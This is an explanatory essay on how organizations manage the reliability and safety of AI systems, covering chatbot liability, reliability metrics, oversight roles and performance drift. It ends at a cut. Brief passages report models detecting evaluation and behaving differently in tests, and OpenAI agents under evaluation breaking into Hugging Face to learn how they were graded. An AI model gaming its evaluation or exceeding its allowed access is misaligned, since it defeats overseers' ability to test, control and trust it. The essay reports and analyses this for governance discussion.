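# How management affects the reliability and safety of AI systems, and whether organizations must oversee them continuously

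## What does it mean to manage the reliability and safety of an AI system?

Managing an AI system means deciding what job it should do and under what conditions, how much failure or harm is tolerable, and who will monitor the system and be able to stop it once people depend on it. Reliability is whether the system keeps doing its job, and safety is whether it does harm. Many researchers, standards bodies and regulators hold that the organizations that build a system and those that use it need to attend to both for as long as it runs.

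The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerned a wrong answer from a customer-service chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares that the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a traveller who had already flown could still claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page of the airline's website which stated that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied for the refund within a week and wrote to the airline over the winter. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot, an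 Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada still refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not done so. It also had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages,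 or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Rivers decided the case on the care the company had taken, without knowing how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave no information about that, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Anyone at the airline who had compared the chatbot's answers with the policy page could have found the contradiction, but the only correction on record began with a customer's complaint. Courts have since dealt with systems that certainly are AI. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports a finding that Google's AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google disputes the ruling. The trade press article *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots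 invent.

### Reliability without safety, and the reverse

Reliability is how dependably a system does its intended job over a stated period and under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Both definitions are close to those in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. The paper defines a safe system as one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

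Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system always follows the hospital's dosing table, but the table has no entry for patients with failing kidneys, for whom the standard dose is toxic. The system is reliable, since it does the job the hospital gave it, but it is unsafe. The hospital then adds a rule that if a patient's kidney results are missing or abnormal, the system recommends nothing and passes the case to a pharmacist. This makes the system safe, but few doctors would call it reliable, because laboratory results often come late, leaving doctors without a recommendation for a third of their patients.

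Real accidents have shown that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The engineers had understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the onboard software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had each worked as designed. Dulac and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people and the organization around it, so nobody can establish it by testing the parts separately.

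An AI system can have a high average score and still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of their twelve measures, consistency, shows how agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of repeated runs of a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half has an average success rate of 50% and a consistency score of 1, the maximum. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has the same average but a consistency score of 0. A manager can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks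 it can do, but can't know which of the second agent's attempts will fail.

### What a claim of reliability needs

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions, and evidence. Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and settings for which the system's performance has been demonstrated. For an airline's chatbot, a failure might be any answer that contradicts the airline's published policy. The operating conditions might be customers' questions about fares, in the languages the airline supports, under the current policy. The evidence might be a sample of answers that staff have checked against that policy.

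Defining failure takes the most judgement. Pan and colleagues count unacceptable conduct as failure, such as an unauthorized action or a breach of privacy, even when the final result is correct. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. By that standard, the hospital's cautious dosing system may be reliable after all, though staff on a ward short of pharmacists may disagree.

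Evidence about an AI system can also become outdated. If someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the workflow around it, Pan and colleagues want the change documented and the affected parts retested, because the old results may not hold for the new configuration.

Finally, a count of failures can mislead without a measure of exposure, which is how much the system was used, in tasks, hours or miles. Suppose a system fails 12 times in 10,000 tasks one month and 18 times in 20,000 tasks the next. The number of failures has risen by half, but the failure rate has fallen by a quarter, from 0.12% to 0.09%. A manager who saw only the counts might withdraw a system that was doing no worse. However, the lower rate is not enough evidence to announce an improvement. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the 30 failures would have split into 10 and 20 on average, and chance alone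 often produces a split of 12 and 18 instead.

Pan and colleagues show a sharper reversal in the records of self-driving cars that four companies tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They count each disengagement, an exit from autonomous mode, as a failure and measure exposure by mileage.

| Company | Disengagements | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
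| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate, while Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements at seven times Waymo's rate. Over the two years, Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's decline was too small to distinguish from chance, and Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

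Even a correct failure rate counts only the kind of failure that somebody chose to define. If a test car did something dangerous and nobody took over, the disengagement count left it out. A rate also doesn't measure how severe the failures were. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well on average.

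### Who management is, and what only it can decide

Engineers can measure a failure rate of 0.09%, but the measurement doesn't settle whether that rate is good enough. Dulac and colleagues point out that a navy could reduce accidents on its aircraft carriers by slowing the landings, flying only in perfect weather and using only its most experienced pilots, though this would compromise training for combat. Data can inform a choice about how much risk to accept, but the choice is also moral and political, and someone with authority over the whole organization has to make it.

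That authority is spread over several levels. The board of directors sets how much risk the organization will bear and holds the executives to it. The executives allocate money and staff. The heads of product and of risk judge whether a system is ready, and they often disagree. Line managers run the daily work in which people rely on the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight, which is watching what others do, from control, which is the ability to start, constrain or end an action. The paper cites management research which found that a board cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once. Someone closer to the system must therefore have the power to switch it off, and must know in advance that they have it.

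Four decisions in particular cannot come from the technical staff alone.

- **Budget.** Monitoring costs money, and some organizations avoid it for that reason, according to participants in the workshops behind Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report.
- **Release.** NIST wants the decision to deploy to rest on an assessment of risks, costs and benefits in the particular setting, with input from a broad set of interested parties. A good test score is only one part of that.
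- **Authority to stop.** An engineer who sees a fault at night needs to know whether shutting down a profitable service is within their power.
- **Who is answerable.** NIST's framework calls for clearly defined roles and a set frequency of review. Air Canada's defence, had it succeeded, would have left the chatbot to answer for itself.

Often these decisions fall to two organizations. A developer builds or trains an AI model or system, and a deployer uses it in its own work or services. A company that trains a model to read X-rays is a developer, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. One firm can be both. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the terms in the EU's AI Act, calls the developer a "provider" and also applies that word to a firm that has others build a system and puts it into service under its own name. An airline that hired a contractor to build an AI chatbot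 and ran it under the airline's brand could be both a provider and a deployer.

The distinction between developers and deployers matters because each lacks information the other has. Rao and colleagues found that developers do not know how customers use a model unless the deployer monitors this use and reports back, while deployers often know little about the model's data and components. The gap is widest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Manheim and Homewood note that the developer of such a model generally has no oversight of what others do with it, which leaves the deployer to manage it alone, regardless of who is formally responsible.

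### Approval once, or oversight throughout

Continuous oversight means watching, reviewing and correcting a system for as long as it is in use, with the authority to change or stop it. An organization can instead test a system, have a committee approve it, and then let it run until somebody complains. The EU's AI Act has terms for the work before and after release. A conformity assessment shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In post-market monitoring, the provider collects experience from actual use to find out whether the system needs correcting.

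A single approval would be enough if the test resembled real use and neither changed afterwards, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these conditions hold. Most tests before release take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The data may also change after launch, a problem known as drift.

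The way a system is used can change too, even if its software doesn't. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes a passenger who can take the wheel when heavy rain blinds the sensors. If the operator starts sending the car out with only children inside, the plan fails, even though every earlier test result still holds.

Not every system warrants this effort. Manheim and Homewood suggest that AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, arguably needs no further oversight because its models come with their own content filters and the game adds little risk. They would accept a developer's decision to forgo oversight if the developer openly stated the reasons. Otherwise, a developer could easily dismiss a product as only entertainment without having checked its risks.

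Useful oversight combines monitoring, human review and audits. Monitoring means regularly measuring a system in use to detect changes in its behaviour. In human review, a person checks individual outputs or actions before or after they take effect. In an audit, examiners, preferably people who do not run the system, periodically check whether the organization's records and controls are what it believes them to be.

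Oversight helps only if someone acts on the findings. For organizations that have no better measure of oversight, Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude one, which is to multiply coverage by detection by remediation. Suppose a company monitors 80% of a system's uses, detects half of the failures among them and corrects 90% of those it detects. If failures are spread evenly, it corrects 36% of all failures. If nobody has the authority to change the system, remediation is zero, and so is the product, however much the company spends on monitoring.

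## Is AI different enough from earlier technologies to need more management attention?

Organizations managed software, aircraft and medicines long before they had AI, and those technologies also fail, change and behave unexpectedly. Anyone who claims that AI needs more management attention therefore has to show what existing management leaves out.

The usual starting point is *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, an information systems editorial by Berente, Gu and colleagues (2021). It describes managing AI as making decisions about three connected features: autonomy, learning and inscrutability. An argument for continuous oversight that starts from these features has four steps.

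1. A single approval before launch is enough only if the organization can specify what the system will do, the system stays the same afterwards, and someone can trace a failure to its cause.
2. Autonomy takes away the fixed specification, learning takes away the stable product, and inscrutability takes away the traceable cause.
3. Without these three supports, an organization can find and correct failures in time only by watching the system in use.
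4. Organizations must therefore oversee AI systems continuously.

The conclusion that AI needs *more* attention than earlier technologies also depends on those technologies having mostly kept the three supports, and most of the disagreement is about whether they did.

### What autonomy, learning and inscrutability take away

Suppose a bank replaces its loan-screening program with an AI system trained on ten years of the bank's loans. The old program rejected anyone whose debts exceeded 40% of their income, a rule the bank's credit committee had written. The AI system accepts or rejects most applicants without a loan officer.

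Autonomy is the ability to act without a person's intervention. A tester could check the old program by entering an applicant with debts at 41% of income and seeing whether the program rejected them. The bank gave the new system only a goal, to predict who will repay, and left it to find the criteria. No document states what the system should decide about a given applicant, so nobody can check its decisions against a specification. Autonomy is a matter of degree. *A.I. go by many names* (2024) notes that a program for linear regression, the textbook method of fitting a line to data, technically meets a common definition of AI, since it takes in data, pursues a goal and improves its fit as the data grow. But the regression program has no authority to choose the parameters.

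AI systems that learn use data to improve. If a bank retrains its loan system every month on the latest repayments, the system that rejects applicants in June is different from the one the credit committee approved in January. An ordinary IT department relies on a program staying the same until someone installs a new version.

A system is inscrutable to a person who cannot understand how it reached its output. A loan officer may not understand something that is clear to an engineer, though with large models the engineer often doesn't understand it either. When an applicant complained about the old program, staff could find the 40% rule and change it if it was wrong. The new system's decision comes from a great many numerical weights, none of which means much by itself. In *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston describe how Google's image-recognition algorithm classified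 Black people as gorillas. Google reportedly fixed the problem by blocking that image category. It remained unclear whether the developers could not find a fuller solution, lacked the resources to look for one, or had some other reason.

Many researchers have repeated this account of AI, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The editorial introduced a special issue of the journal *MIS Quarterly*. The *Call for Papers MISQ Special Issue on Managing AI* called it an open question how far knowledge about managing IT applies to AI. Yet the same four editors required every paper to "distinguish fundamentally between AI and other forms of digital technologies", and ruled out papers that simply applied existing IT theory. A scholar who had found that ordinary IT management works well for AI would have had trouble publishing there. Koukouvinou and Holmström (2022), in *AI Management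 Beyond the Narratives of Dystopian Nightmares and Utopian Dreams*, reviewed 84 publications and also state that AI management differs from IT management. But this statement isn't an independent finding, because it appears in their introduction and cites Berente and colleagues.

The answer also depends on the definition of AI. Berente and colleagues treat AI as a moving frontier of computing rather than a fixed set of techniques. By that definition, AI will always look new, because a technique stops counting as AI once it becomes routine. A manager therefore can't tell from the label alone how much attention a system needs.

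### What recent systems add

Four more premises fit the systems of the 2020s better.

The first is that using an AI system changes it. Grote and colleagues call AI the first technology for which this is fundamentally true, because developers train it on data produced before and during its use. This can go wrong in the bank's system, which learns about repayment only from the people it accepts. If it wrongly rejects a group of reliable applicants, they never get the chance to repay, and the next month's training data contain no sign of the mistake.

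Also, one model can serve many purposes. The same language model may draft letters, summarize medical notes and answer questions about refunds. Its developer cannot test every use customers will find for it, and nobody has written a specification for most of those uses, so each deployer has to decide what counts as failure in its own case.

Suppliers can change a model remotely. Many deployers use a model through a supplier's cloud service without holding a copy, and they may not know when the supplier replaces the model.

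Finally, AI agents act without a person approving each step. An agent asked to repair a program may edit files, run commands and send messages for hours. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails checks each one before sending it, but an agent's actions don't get that check unless a manager insists on it. An early mistake can also affect everything the agent does afterwards.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

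*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional. Its authors, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

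In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) view AI as a normal technology mainly because new capabilities affect society gradually. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organizations adopt the products and slowly rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks arise during deployment, when organizations and policymakers have many chances to intervene. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot escape them by improving its own design.

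The view that AI is a normal technology gives managers no reason to oversee it less, but it does imply that they can use existing methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will take up a growing share of what people do at work. They also warn that the social effects of powerful technologies are hard to predict, so institutions will have to respond quickly as those effects emerge. In the trade press, TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* likewise recommends human oversight and proven management practices, and compares AI projects with earlier moves to cloud computing.

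The dispute is sharper over what governments should do. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument, but thinks AI differs fundamentally from earlier technologies because it develops capabilities that even its developers don't know about. He believes this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, largely by comparing AI with earlier technologies. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no such physical bottleneck. They also point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software vulnerabilities. Anyone could download these tools for free, and defenders came to use them routinely.

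That is a strong reply to a proposal for bans, but it doesn't address Thompson's observation that developers do not know everything their models can do. This observation matters more to a manager than the bans do, because an organization that cannot list a system's capabilities when it approves the system has a reason to keep checking it afterwards.

An incident in 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to place more emphasis on management. Hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation got access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a model is still in development or under test.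 This is a substantial change from their earlier position that risks arise at deployment. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem, and they now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

Other writers think that describing AI as autonomous can lead people to hold management less responsible than they should. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the OpenAI agents "rogue" or "autonomous". They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may end up building the company's defence for it, when they should be examining the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. Air Canada tried a similar defence with a far simpler chatbot.

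Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends his and Kapoor's view "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself recursively. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that their original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. But a bank can decide how closely to watch its loan system this year without settling whether such a break is coming.

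### Software was never finished either

Much ordinary software has never had the fixed specification and stability that the four-step argument uses to distinguish it from AI. In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system, began to formulate what became known as Lehman's laws of software evolution.

Lehman distinguished programs that people can finish from those they can't. A program that computes square roots has an exact specification, so once it is correct it stays correct. A payroll system's specification is never final, because it depends on tax law, pay agreements and the habits of its users. Lehman called programs like the payroll system E-type because they are embedded in the real world. His law of continuing change is that an E-type program becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. His law of increasing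 complexity is that each adaptation makes the program harder to understand unless someone works to simplify it. He later added a law that the program's quality will appear to decline unless its owners rigorously maintain it.

Lehman also saw that a program of this sort changes the world it serves. Once a company installs a payroll system, its clerks work differently and ask for new features, which the next version has to provide. So Grote and colleagues go too far when they call AI the first technology to be fundamentally reshaped by use. But somebody asked for each change to the payroll system and a programmer wrote it, whereas repayment data alter the decisions of the bank's loan system without anyone having to ask for the change or even know about it.

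Security gave software companies another reason to keep monitoring their products. An essay in The Regulatory Review explains that a programmer can prove a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, but no technical method can show that there are none. Most organizations that develop software therefore run a permanent program to find and repair vulnerabilities for as long as a product is in use, and they did so before large language models existed.

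### What aircraft, reactors and medicines already have

According to the same essay in The Regulatory Review, people trust aircraft, tall buildings and medicine because of how they are managed, not because of the equipment. A sensor in an aircraft engine, for example, is useless without a maintenance team to act on its readings. The essay argues that AI also needs staff, training and continuing maintenance, with a budget for all of them. It contrasts AI with a telephone system or a human resources database, which it claims an organization can redeploy without such effort. Lehman would have accepted that claim only for the telephone system.

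Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals all require oversight after launch, even when testing before launch went well. Aviation regulators can order airlines to inspect or modify aircraft years after certifying them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials that often include only a few thousand patients, too few to reveal rare harms, and manufacturers must keep reporting adverse reactions once a medicine is on the market. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, after five years on the American market, because a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

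These industries also show that oversight systems can fail. Grote and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots could not override the actions of flawed software. They note that its design shows how business interests can take priority over safe interaction between people and machines. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after its second fatal crash.

### Testing the premises

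The premise that AI systems learn during use is not literally true of many current systems. Training sets a language model's weights, and in most products those weights stay fixed while people use it. If a customer corrects an airline's chatbot on Monday, the correction does not improve the model's answers to another customer on Tuesday.

But a deployed product is more than its weights, and the rest of it does change:

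- The deployer edits the model's instructions, the documents it searches or the tools it can use.
- The supplier replaces the model, or adjusts the filters around it.
- Some products store notes on earlier conversations, which affect later answers.
- Users bring new questions, while prices, laws and company policies move on.

When a deployer edits the instructions, it knows when the change happened and can rerun its tests that day. It can do the same after a supplier's change if the contract requires notice or lets the deployer stay on a fixed version. But the deployer gets no notice when customers start asking about something new. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.4*, a copy of guidance from NIST, recommends regular monitoring for this kind of drift. So for a model with fixed weights, the best reason for continuous oversight is Lehman's law of continuing change, which already applied to payroll systems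 decades ago.

AI makes this old problem harder to notice. A payroll program often stops with an error when it is given a tax code it does not recognize. A language model asked about a policy that changed last week usually gives a fluent answer based on the old policy, and the customer has no sign that anything is wrong.

The other premises also hold in a weaker form. Managers largely decide how much autonomy a model has. The same model has very little when it drafts letters for staff to read and a great deal when it has access to a payment system. Dangerous autonomy also existed before AI. In August 2012 an ordinary trading program at the American firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. AI agents extend this risk to work with no fixed sequence of steps, where a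 programmer can't list in advance everything the system might do.

Not every AI system is inscrutable. A loan officer can read a short decision tree, which is a list of yes-or-no questions, from top to bottom. People can also manage something they don't understand. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. In the meantime, doctors used it by observing what happened to patients. But when the cause of a fault is unknown, it is hard to tell whether a correction has removed the fault or only the example that somebody reported, as with Google's blocked image category.

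Like a language model, a spreadsheet serves many purposes, but its user writes the formulas and can inspect them. Suppliers of cloud software have changed their products remotely for years. When a supplier updates accounting software, it can list the functions it has altered, and the sums should come out as before. But the supplier of a language model can't list all the questions that a new version will answer differently.

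### Unique, or an unusual combination?

Each of these features has some precedent, so AI is not unique in having them, but the case for continuous oversight holds if the system in question fails to meet any one of the conditions for relying on a single approval. Medicines and payroll systems don't meet those conditions either, and it would be odd to exempt AI from oversight because other things need it too.

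The claim that AI needs more attention than earlier technologies is harder to establish, and it depends on AI's combination of features. In older fields, people who lacked one way of managing risk could usually rely on another. Doctors in 1960 did not know how aspirin worked, but they could draw on sixty years of experience with the same molecule. Knight Capital's trading program acted too fast for anyone to check each order, but investigators could trace its failure to old code on a server that a technician had not updated. An AI agent that runs on a supplier's model may act quickly, change without warning and fail for reasons that nobody can find.

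A rough calculation shows how two of these features make each other worse. Suppose a system handles 1,000 tasks a day and has a fault that causes a serious error in 1 task out of 10,000. If nobody can find the fault by examining the model, staff can learn of it only by seeing it happen. The chance of at least one occurrence in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, if the tasks are independent. That chance reaches 95% after about 30,000 tasks, or 30 days. If the model stays the same for years, staff will see the fault many times and can plan around it. But if the supplier replaces the model every 14 days, a version with this fault has about a 25% chance of being replaced before the fault appears, and whatever staff have learned about one version may not apply to the next. The calculation also assumes that staff recognize the fault when they see it.

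Not every AI system has this combination, and managers can often remove part of it. The deployer in the example could ask for a fixed version of the model, limit it to one kind of task and require a person to approve any action that is hard to undo. The system would then be much closer to ordinary software, with an ordinary need for maintenance. These choices usually have drawbacks, because a fixed version misses improvements and human approval takes time. But they show why Berente and colleagues were right to treat autonomy, learning and inscrutability as things managers can decide, rather than facts they have to accept.

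How much extra attention a system needs also depends on what the organization already does. Staff at a hospital pharmacy that reports adverse drug reactions are used to collecting weak signs of harm and acting on them, and they could extend that work to an AI system that recommends doses. The same hospital's IT department may have approved its appointment software years ago and not examined it since. If the IT department buys the dosing system, it will probably follow the same routine.

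## Why does an AI system that worked at launch stop working well?

A test before launch measures how well one version of a system handles one set of cases. After launch, the system can get worse even if nobody alters it, because the cases or the right answers change. Alterations can also make it worse, often when they are meant to improve something else. Researchers have measured both kinds of decline, mostly in hospitals, but have also found systems that hardly declined for years.

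### The mix of cases changes

Suppose a company uses an AI system to sort its customers' emails, and the system sorts 95% of simple requests correctly but only 70% of complaints. At launch, 90% of the emails are requests, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. A year later, complaints make up 40% of the emails, and accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. The error rate has doubled, from 7.5% to 15%, although the model hasn't changed and sorts each type of email as accurately as before.

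Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of input *x* occurs, written P(*x*), that leaves the correct answer *y* for each input unchanged. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used in a clinic for younger ones.

The frequency of the outcome, P(*y*), can also change, which statisticians call label shift. It matters most for systems that flag rare events, because when the event becomes rarer, more of the flags are false alarms. The US Veterans Health Administration has an algorithm that estimates each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2020. Among patients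 in the riskiest tenth, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant 18,288 more false alarms. Yet the algorithm classified 89.9% of all veterans correctly in both the first and last years.

Most of this decline happened because fewer patients went into hospital or died, not because the algorithm got worse at identifying them. It caught about 48% of these patients at both the start and the end. But their share of all veterans fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mainly once the COVID-19 pandemic began, and the algorithm flags a tenth of patients however many are at risk. Even if it had caught exactly the same share as before, that drop would have lowered the 18.3% to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 of the algorithm's inputs had shifted, such as the number of telehealth visits, but retraining it without those inputs did not reduce the decline. Whatever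 their cause, the additional false alarms were a problem for managers deciding which patients should get extra care.

### The right answers change

Concept shift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each answer given a particular input. For example, a bank's loan system may have learned that applicants with a certain income and level of debt usually repay. If interest rates then rise sharply, the same kinds of people may still apply, so P(*x*) stays the same, but more of them default. In medicine, Guan and colleagues note that a new guideline can change the correct diagnosis for the same test results. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new treatment that changes how a disease progresses.

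Concept shift is harder to deal with than a change in the mix. The company that sorts emails can still rely on its 95% and 70% figures, but the bank's old records are now misleading about the kinds of applicants they describe.

Inputs can also lose their meaning when staff change how they work. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their settings. Kopanitsa measured ranking and calibration, because a model often does well on one but not the other. Ranking is measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the stated risks match actual rates. For example, about 20% of the patients with a stated risk of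 20% should have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the stated risks are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Calibration slope before launch | Calibration slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of inpatients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
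| Patient outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually slipped first. In the first six months, the AUROC of the deterioration and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes had already dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. By then, a hospital that raised an alarm above a fixed level of predicted risk would have raised it for the wrong number of patients. The decline had little connection with changes in the patients' demographics and a much stronger one with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. This is only an association, from four systems in one organization, and Kopanitsa excluded any system that its owners had retrained.

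Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found an even wider gap between ranking and calibration. They trained a model on two years of emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, to predict which patients would need a bed. Then they tested it, unchanged, on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its average AUROC, the usual research measure, was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 of the training years. But when they added up the predicted probabilities to forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day, the forecast was off by 7.4 beds on average, at a hospital that admitted roughly 60 patients a day. The error was about half a bed in the best quarter and 13 in the worst, which would have given a bed manager good reason to complain.

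### Acting on a prediction changes the evidence

Hospitals use prediction models to change what happens to patients, which can make accurate predictions look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, and prompt treatment prevents half of the 60 expected cases. Only 30 patients then develop low blood pressure, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on these records, the new version may rate such patients as fairly low risk. Staff would then stop treating them early, and more of them would develop low blood pressure.

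Feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a model gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves a blood-oxygenating machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After the model is retrained on their deaths, it gives the next such patient a 0% chance. Even if the machine has since improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records will never show it, because none of them receive the treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same danger when a prediction of death leads doctors to withdraw life support.

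*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on how models change the data they are used on, writes the distribution of that data as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. In ordinary drift the data change for outside reasons, but here they depend on which model is used, so each retrained version can create a new mismatch. People outside the organization can cause this too. If a school's model predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home, a family that finds out can buy books to improve the prediction.

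The best available estimates of these effects come from a simulation reported in I.M. Matters (2023), a magazine for American internists. Researchers used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate hospitals acting on a model's predictions of death and then retraining it. After one retraining, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. A model can also spoil the data for a different one. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been acting on a model for kidney injury. Real losses would depend on how often staff follow the predictions and how well the treatments work.

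A model that prevents harm and a model that has decayed can produce the same records, so managers can have trouble knowing which one they have. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes how telling them apart gets harder when new standards of care or other AI tools prompt some of the same treatments as the model.

### Somebody changes the model or the software around it

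An AI system can stop working well when its supplier replaces the underlying model. In an early study of this problem, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from different months. According to Guan and colleagues' summary, performance changed in writing code, solving mathematical problems and answering sensitive questions, and GPT-4 became worse at following users' instructions. An update that improves one ability can weaken another. Guan and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology examination twice, several months apart, and answered 25.5% of the questions differently the second time. That figure overstates the decline, since the same model can give different answers on the same day and some of the changes may have been improvements.

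The quality of a model's answers can fall even when the supplier has not meant to change the model at all. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why users of its Claude models had been getting worse answers since early August. The faults were in the servers and software that ran the models:

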